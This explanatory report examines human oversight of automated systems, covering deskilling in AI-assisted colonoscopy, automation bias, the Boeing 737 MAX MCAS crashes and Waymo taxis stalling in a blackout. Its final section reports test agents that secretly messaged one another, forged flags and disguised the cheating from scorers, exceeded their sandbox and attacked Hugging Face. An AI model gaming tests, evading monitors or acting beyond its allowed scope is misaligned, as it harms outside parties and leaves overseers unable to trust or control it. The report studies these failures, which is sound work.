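A random draw decided which days had the tool, but the comparison between the months before and the months after was not randomised. The rate also fell most where it started highest. At one centre it fell 12 percentage points from almost 40%. Chance may account for some of that high starting rate, and that part would have disappeared with or without AI.

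Another reason for caution is that even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas less often than before it arrived (last row of the table), though this difference could be due to chance. A busier clinic or patients with fewer growths could explain a lower rate both with and without the tool. Reliance on AI could also explain it, if doctors searched less carefully every day and the tool only partly made up for this.

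A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a similar tool. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they gave it up. If the two studies' measures are comparable, this result narrowly rules out a lasting fall as large as the Polish one.

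The two studies can both be right. Yuichi Mori worked on both. The Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably lost the habit of searching carefully but not the ability. The Norwegian study was not randomised either, and three of its seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

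Both tools only mark growths in a video, so neither is general-purpose AI. A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis hands over reasoning rather than visual search, and skill at reasoning might fade faster, more slowly or not at all. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

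In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from loss of skill, which are easy to confuse. Automation bias occurs when a doctor defers to a wrong suggestion in the moment. Loss of skill builds up over months because a tool does part of the work and the doctor practises that part less.

A doctor shows automation bias if she passes quickly over a stretch of bowel because the tool has marked nothing there, and misses a growth. She has lost skill if the tool breaks down a year later and she misses a growth that she would have found before she started using it. Automation bias can do harm from the first day, even when the doctor is an expert, while lost skill appears only when the tool is off or wrong.

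Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marks may keep waiting for them when it is off. This is conjecture, and Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to the letters.

### Which errors do people catch?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

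The workers caught 82% of errors with wrong digits, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those they could spot only by applying the rules in the instructions.

Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This extra effort made them more reluctant to object. Bengio and colleagues report that they rejected fewer figures and so let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers.

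People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. This is only a correlation, and fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey about their attitudes. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference, although the researchers had expected early mistakes to make people more careful.

Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the results can't show how many mistakes the same people would have made alone. Many of them probably missed the hardest errors because the rules were difficult, not because they trusted a machine. Online workers also have little reason to care about a company's emissions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their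 own field, and similar studies that did find a bias among experts found a much weaker one.

### Why a human reviewer may not restore safety

Suppose a benefits office uses AI for 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 82% of the errors leaves nine, while one who catches 31% leaves about 35. Judging by the experiment, the same person could do either, depending on the kind of error. A language model's mistakes are often fluent and plausible, so they may be more like the errors that people missed.

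Reviewers also make some correct decisions wrong. If the second reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 errors and brings the office's total to 49, almost as many as with no review.

| Errors by the AI in 1,000 decisions | Share of errors caught | Share of right decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0% | 10 |
| 50 | 40% | 0% | 30 |
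| 50 | 40% | 2% | 49 |
| 10 | 40% | 2% | 26 |

In the last row, the AI has improved and makes only 10 errors. The reviewer is no worse than before but now introduces more errors than they correct, because the AI makes few mistakes to catch and most of the decisions they could change are already right. An office that introduced review when its AI was poor would notice this only if it measured the effect of review again after each new version.

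A second reviewer helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of errors, two reduce 50 errors to 18. But if both miss the errors that require knowledge of the rules, the second will mostly catch errors the first has already caught. A legal duty of human oversight can ensure that someone looks at a decision, but not that this person knows something the AI doesn't. A caseworker who has spoken to the applicant may know much more than the AI, and is worth having even if she misses most of the typing errors.

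### Doctors with language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw a sourced answer to each from CORA, an assistant that runs on a language model, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

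In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the convincing sources were not assigned at random, so they may have come with harder questions. Still, the result is worrying, because people tell users of language models to check the sources.

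The published counts also show that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were with its help. The main reason was that physicians did not always accept its correct advice. In 61 of the 171 cases where CORA was right and the physician had started with a wrong answer, the physician did not adopt the right one. Automation bias was a smaller factor. Physicians gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice. A course that taught these physicians to distrust AI in general could have made them less accurate.

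Other researchers have also found that people with AI often do no better than AI alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, especially when making decisions. The combination tended to work best where people alone were better than the AI. That autumn Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported a randomised trial with GPT-4, an older model from OpenAI, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians who could use GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed well by itself.

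*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials with better results for doctors. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In the other, published in 2026, AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. Physicians with AI still did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

The trials undermine the assumption that a doctor plus an AI must be safer than either alone, but they don't show that hospitals should leave diagnosis to AI. In a written case, someone has already chosen the relevant facts, while a doctor in a clinic has to notice what the patient leaves out.

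### Which skills can safely lapse?

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that it is acceptable for doctors to become less skilled at spotting growths during colonoscopy if a tool does this reliably, because doctors can then spend more attention on inspecting hidden folds of the bowel and judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading.

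Whether patients gain overall depends on how much the tool helps and how often it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI arrives, 36% with the tool on, and 22% with it off. If the tool is on for 95% of examinations, the overall rate is

0.95 × 36 + 0.05 × 22 = 35.3%

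Patients as a group would be better off if the tool was on for more than about 43% of examinations, even though doctors' detection rate without it had fallen by a fifth.

The figure of 36% is the weak point because it may exaggerate what the tool adds. The trials compared the same doctors' work with and without the tool, and relying on AI may already have made them less careful when it was off. In the Polish centres, the detection rate was three percentage points higher on days with the tool than on days without it in the same months, but three points lower than before the tool arrived.

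Experienced doctors may also gain little from the tool. In a randomised trial published in January 2024, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, their detection rate was 43% without AI and 44% with it. The experienced Norwegians didn't improve either, while their less experienced colleagues improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool. That gain did not clearly last. But beginners who use AI don't necessarily learn less. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with such a tool later performed better on their own, though the study covered only six doctors.

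Doctors who use AI to find growths during colonoscopies need to keep enough skill to find the ones it misses, because the tool gives no sign when it overlooks one. They also need to be able to work without it during a breakdown. By contrast, people can safely forget long division because calculators hardly ever fail, and people usually notice when one does.

### Remedies

One proposal is for doctors to practise regularly with the AI off, with separate records of how they perform with and without it. The records seem clearly worthwhile, since nobody would have noticed the Polish fall without them. The case for practice is weaker, because the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did 47% of their examinations without the tool after it arrived. That is far more practice than most hospitals would schedule. If AI caused the fall, working without it that often did not prevent it.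 Practice might work better if doctors found out afterwards what they had missed, but researchers have yet to test this.

Organisations can also test their reviewers with planted errors. Bengio and colleagues mention these "reliance drills" as a way to monitor whether staff depend too much on AI. The benefits office could slip 20 wrong decisions into a month's work. If staff catch eight, their catch rate is 40%, and the office can estimate how many real errors get through. It would have to withdraw the planted decisions before they reached anyone.

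However, the drill only tests how well staff catch the kinds of errors that are planted. An office that plants mistyped figures might measure a catch rate of 82% and feel safe, while its staff catch only 31% of the errors that require knowledge of the rules to spot. It would do better to plant copies of mistakes its AI has made.

Changes to what the user sees have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, sources helped physicians accept good advice but made them worse at resisting bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial that began in January 2026, in which physicians see how accurate the model usually is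 and a colour that signals its confidence in each case. The colour can direct their attention to doubtful answers, but when the model is confident and wrong, the colour may mislead them as a convincing source does.

All of these remedies take time, and people use AI largely to save time. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to make a decision and eight to check the AI's version properly, the office saves only two minutes. A two-minute check would save eight, so a busy office has a strong reason to shorten the check.

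## Equipment: the Boeing 737 MAX and driverless taxis in a blackout

When software controls a moving machine, the people in charge can't always stop and look again, as a doctor can when she doubts an AI's mark on a screen. They may have only seconds to notice an error, and they have to cope with its effects while they look for the cause. In 2018 the software on a Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to work out what was wrong. During a blackout in 2025, hundreds of driverless taxis needed human advice on the same afternoon, and many stood in the street until they got it.

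### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. The aircraft had a new system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). An aircraft stalls, or loses lift, if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. When a sensor showed a steep angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

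MCAS was conventional software, not AI, so the accident can't show how a trained model would behave in a cockpit.

The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. That morning it used the left one, which a mechanic had installed the day before. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated this sensor, which read about 21 degrees higher than the other.

Indonesian investigators reconstructed the flight from its recorders. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS works only when the flaps, the panels that give the wings extra lift at low speed, are fully retracted. Two minutes after take-off the pilots retracted them, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots extended the flaps again, but when they retracted them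 a second time, at 6:25 a.m., MCAS resumed.

The captain could raise the nose with a switch on his control wheel, but the switch also reset MCAS. MCAS then paused for five seconds and pushed the nose down again because the sensor still showed a steep angle. This happened 21 times in just over five minutes, and the captain corrected it each time. Meanwhile the first officer answered the air traffic controllers and searched the handbook for a checklist on unreliable speed readings, which did not cover the stabiliser.

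At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how often he had been correcting the nose. The first officer used the same switch, but too briefly. In the table, a lower setting means the stabiliser pushes the nose further down.

| Time | Movement | Setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6:31:00 | | 5.4 |
| 6:31:00 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
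| 6:31:15 | MCAS, down for 3 seconds, then first officer, up for 1 | 2.9 |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS, down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force, and the aircraft was still descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea seconds later, and everyone on board died.

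Short presses on the switch were about the worst response, because each one reset MCAS without undoing what it had done. If the pilots had stopped using the switch, MCAS would not have reset. They could also have cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches. The previous flight's crew did this on the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely. That crew had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and still needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. Their entry in the aircraft's log mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switches, so the next crew did not know about either.

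### How the design passed its safety checks

Some parts of the aircraft did not work properly. The sensor was misaligned, and the alert that should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed did not. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing had discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. But MCAS itself, which pushed the aircraft into the sea, worked as specified, and the American regulator had certified the aircraft.

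The weakness was Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds, as official guidance said, and could hold the nose up with the column alone. Because of this, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", a category that allows up to one such failure in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" rating, the next category up, would have lowered the limit to one in 10 million, which generally means using two sensors.

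The calculation included the chance that a sensor would fail but not the chance that the crew would respond wrongly. If a sensor fails once every million flight hours and one crew in ten fails to recover, the fault causes an average of one crash every 10 million hours. Assuming that every crew recovers reduces that estimate to zero. In practice, only one of the three crews known to have faced the fault on a passenger flight recovered.

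Two other changes made the assumption less safe. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled this while MCAS was active, because pilots who pulled back near a stall would otherwise have switched MCAS off when it was needed. During development, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The manuals and pilot training did not mention MCAS.

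On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian news agency ENA (2022), the country's transport minister said that the left sensor failed immediately after take-off and sent false data to the flight controls. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, agrees that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, but disputes other parts of the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The NTSB says that a bird most likely knocked off the sensor's vane. It also says that Boeing had sent all operators information about MCAS four months before the crash; if so, telling pilots that the system existed was not enough to prevent it.

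The software changes Boeing made after the crashes needed no new technology. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column.

### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cut off electricity to almost a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 829 driverless taxis that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Their software relies heavily on machine learning, but it was built for driving and is not general-purpose AI.

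According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The worker gives advice but does not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

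Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car that was keeping a fire engine from a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at the burning substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's line for emergency services 31 times and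 once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

It is unclear how many cars stalled. In January a Waymo representative declined to give officials the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA later wrote that over 1,500 taxis had stalled, which is almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) is probably correct in reporting that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, so many cars must have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

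The power cut would have disrupted transport even without Waymo. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and trains and trams ran a reduced service. But in a jam of ordinary cars, a firefighter can tell the drivers to move.

### Why the requests piled up

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a sensible precaution can fail when many cars need it at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. During a blackout, each moving car makes a request every ten minutes on average, and a waiting car makes no new requests.

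| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute at the start | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | About 5 | 30 seconds |
| 800 | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 1,200 | 120 | 800 | 20 minutes |

With 800 cars, twice as many requests arrive as the staff can answer, so at first the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. It stops growing when only 400 cars are still moving, because they make 40 requests a minute, which is all the staff can answer. Any cars beyond the first 400 lengthen the queue without increasing the number moving. A company that tested the rule with 100 cars would see half-minute waits and no sign of this limit.

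The jam itself can lower that limit. If blocked streets make each decision harder and an answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the staff can answer only 20 requests a minute. Then 600 of the 800 cars each wait half an hour.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that something like this may have happened, although he calls it speculation. He had noticed that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may advise a car that cannot move because the car in front of it is still waiting for advice. Smith thinks this is hard to avoid if a company treats each car as independent.

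Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account, but the rule that made cars wait in the road was part of the software, so the management failure is hard to separate from a software fault. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than Waymo claims, because it depends on a person to get it to safety.

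### What Waymo changed

Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency plans and more training for police and firefighters.

In the illustration, halving the number of requests would let the same staff serve 800 cars instead of 400. Hiring 20 more workers would do the same, but most of them would have little to do on a normal day. If each car needs help once every two hours on such a day, 800 cars make fewer than seven requests a minute, which is enough work for about four people. A company would therefore prefer to reduce requests by changing the software.

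Waymo introduced confirmations because a car might misjudge a junction. With fewer confirmations, a car will sometimes cross because of a mistake that a person would have corrected. Whether the change makes streets safer depends on how often the remote workers prevented a mistake, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

The mayor asked for a direct line to the company. A California law that passed in 2024 and took effect in July 2026 goes further. It lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order on to its fleet within two minutes. This should help with cars that are still moving, but a car stuck behind another one cannot leave the area.

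### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make the human part of a job harder. Her article, "Ironies of Automation", dealt mainly with the control rooms of industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process partly because people make mistakes, but leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult.

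The operator now has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and operators get little practice when the system does the work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act.

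Her argument fits Lion Air well. Pilots of the 737 were supposed to know the procedure for a runaway stabiliser by heart, but their MAX training course did not repeat it. When the Lion Air crew needed it, the control column was shaking, several warnings had appeared at once, and a controller was giving them new headings. The stabiliser also stopped and started, whereas the procedure described continuous movement.

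It fits San Francisco less well. Remote workers answer requests every day, so they had probably not lost their skill, but there were too few of them to handle that afternoon's requests. Firefighters and dispatchers were left with the rare and unfamiliar task of moving driverless cars, and they did not work for the company that had automated the cars.

### The safety record of automated machines

Flying became much safer as airliners became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death was one in 350,000 passenger boardings from 1968 to 1977, and one in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, radar, weather forecasts and training also contributed, so the improvement isn't all due to automation. But the record is hard to reconcile with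 the idea that automating a dangerous task generally makes it more dangerous.

Driverless cars also have a good safety record, though a shorter one. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They found that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes in which someone appeared to be seriously injured. The researchers work for Waymo, but American companies have to report such crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check the count. The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars are also involved in fewer deaths. Human drivers on American roads are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over that distance.

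Crash rates also don't measure the kind of harm that occurred in the blackout. A taxi that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes has not crashed, and may even lower the average crash rate because it is standing still. Human drivers make separate mistakes over a year, and the emergency services can deal with them one at a time. If a thousand driverless cars share a rule that fails in a power cut, they all go wrong together, on a day when the city already has an emergency. Driverless cars could reduce a city's injuries every year and still leave it less prepared for a blackout or an earthquake.

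### What authorities advise for power, water and industry

Companies that run power grids, waterworks and factories have good reasons to want AI. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the main US scientific advisory body, describes systems that could forecast electricity demand, detect failing equipment, adjust traffic lights and anticipate floods. It calls combining machine learning with infrastructure "a major step forward".

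Government agencies have been more cautious. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for critical infrastructure that distinguish attacks carried out with AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the way people design or use AI. That November it added a voluntary framework that sets out separate responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, public bodies and civil society. To guard against bad forecasts at a power company, for instance, the developer should disclose the model's known limits and the power company should test the model under its own conditions.

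The most specific advice came in December 2025 from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart, and partners in countries including Britain, Canada and Germany. It concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The agencies ask operators to understand what an AI system can and cannot do, consider whether they need AI, test it, assign responsibility for it, and keep people and fail-safe mechanisms in place. They advise against using language models to make safety decisions and warn, as Bainbridge did, that staff may lose the skills to run a plant by hand.

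At a waterworks, the risk of using AI depends on the task. If a model wrongly predicts that a pump will fail, the company pays for an unnecessary inspection, but if it sets the wrong dose of chlorine, thousands of people may drink the water before anyone notices. A company can follow the agencies' advice and still use AI freely to predict pump failures.

A manual fallback works best when plants fail one at a time. Suppose 50 small waterworks use the same model and rely on a contractor with enough staff to run five of them by hand. The contractor can cope with an ordinary breakdown, but if an update disables the model everywhere, 45 waterworks will be left waiting for staff, much like the cars in the queue.

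### Why learned components are hard to certify

Regulators normally approve safety-critical software by checking how engineers made it. The engineers write down what the software must do, trace each part of the code to one of these requirements, and test it. The process can fail, as it did with MCAS, but it left a record in which investigators could find the faulty assumption.

A learned component has no such rules to trace. An inspector can read all its weights and still not know what it will do in fog. *AI and Critical Systems*, an older article by Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues, noted that using such black boxes in critical systems would require new certification procedures. Regulators are still developing these procedures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn afterwards.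 The first kind is easier to approve because the system in service is the same one that was tested.

Testing is also difficult because a system can do extremely well in the conditions it trained for and badly in slightly different ones. The National Academies give the example of drones that learned to race by trial and error. They beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed them. Such a change would not normally affect a human pilot so much. A test on the original track would not have revealed this weakness.

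Testing in real use can take too long to be practical. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure occurs less than once in 10 million hours, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours without one. At the time of the Lion Air crash, about 250 of the MAX aircraft were in service, each flying an estimated 2,000 hours a year. That fleet would need about 60 years to fly 30 million hours. If the system being tested were an AI model, retraining it during that time would make the earlier hours count for much less. Simulation is faster, but it covers only the situations that someone thought to simulate.

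Engineers usually avoid such long tests by duplicating parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Two copies of a learned model do not give this protection, because they make the same mistake when they receive the same data. Laplante and colleagues suggested using several different models, so that if one fails, the others can continue. This helps only to the extent that the models differ. If developers trained them all on similar pictures of working traffic lights, every model may fail to recognize an unlit one.

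A more promising approach is to surround the learned component with simple, conventional software that limits what it can do. Boeing's fix to MCAS works this way, although MCAS is not AI. The limits on how far and how often the stabiliser moves would protect the aircraft just as well if a neural network gave the commands, and a regulator can check the code for these limits line by line.

Limits of this kind are easy to write for an angle, a pressure or a dose, but much harder for a judgement such as whether it is safe to enter a junction. The usual fallback there is to stop and refer the decision to a person. The designers of a driverless car must then decide where it should wait, and what happens when several hundred cars stop and need a person's decision at the same time.

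## Many agents at once: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Several hundred of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Unlike the software in the taxis that blocked San Francisco, these agents ran on general-purpose models. The taxis had also got in one another's way without exchanging messages.

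Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account of the incident. In the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what the agents wrote. Two of them work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down before acting. Statements below about what agents "believed" or "wanted" are based on that written reasoning.

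### From a shared note to an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. It gave each agent a separate environment without direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, and they all got it from the same internal package store.

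Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not lead to the flag. There were 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave notes in the package store and asked the other agents for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

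Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But a research paper about ExploitGym led them to think that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they began large joint projects to make the cheating look legitimate. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to other agents.

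On 10 July an agent found and posted login details for Hugging Face accounts that people had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent made a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system and downloaded four private collections of code.

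A large share of the agents stopped running at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### How long it took people to notice

Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, during ordinary training.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left and found the first notes | |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | An internal team at OpenAI saw messages and forbidden internet access |
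| 26–27 June | Took control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
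| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The break-in came about 46 days after people at OpenAI first saw the messages, and OpenAI took another nine days to realise its agents were responsible. It found out partly by luck. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details it had come across and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

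OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July and added to it over the following weeks. According to Fortune (2026), the company first publicly described the message board at a security conference on 5 August.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them. In the clearest example, staff traced the alarm of 27 June to the right test and identified the improvised message board, but let the test continue. In early July, the managers responsible for such incidents still did not understand what the messages meant. They were looking for an intruder or a software fault, not for agents organising themselves.

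OpenAI now has a second AI system that monitors agents' reasoning, and says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible but easy to claim afterwards, and another alarm would not have helped if staff had dismissed it like the one in June. A new rule for severe alarms may matter more. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

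### What tests of single agents had shown

OpenAI had long known that individual models cheat. When it reviewed old training records, it found an agent that had to give a social media post a particular time, although the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time. The training process rewarded it for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely.

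OpenAI had also trained models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried this habit over to situations where the tool was off. In one training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. These warning signs were in OpenAI's own data, but the company looked for them only after the attack.

Some things did appear only when many agents interacted. An agent's knowledge normally disappears when its run ends, but on the message board it stayed available to others. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing. Agents with large budgets wanted to know how the scoring worked, so they persuaded others that had nearly used theirs up to try experiments that could end their runs. In a separate project, one agent risked a permanent crash by trying to make its environment restart. It never came back,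 so a lone agent would have learned nothing from the test, but here the others posted warnings not to repeat it.

The agents also seem to have been influenced by each other's example. After one agent showed that the attack on Hugging Face could work, the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. One of them noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

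Tests of single agents reveal little about the risk of an attack by many, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a way into an outside company. A developer that tests 100 agents separately has a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If the developer then runs 30,000 isolated agents, it should expect about three break-ins. But if 1,000 of the agents share a message board and one of them posts a method that works, all 1,000 can use it the same day. Even if the developer had measured the rate for single agents perfectly, its estimate of the size of the attack could be too low by a factor of several hundred.

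The board's contribution is easy to exaggerate, though. In the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and much of their coordination may have wasted time. A few individual agents made the main discoveries that gave them access to Hugging Face, so one persistent agent might have managed a smaller break-in alone.

### What drove the agents

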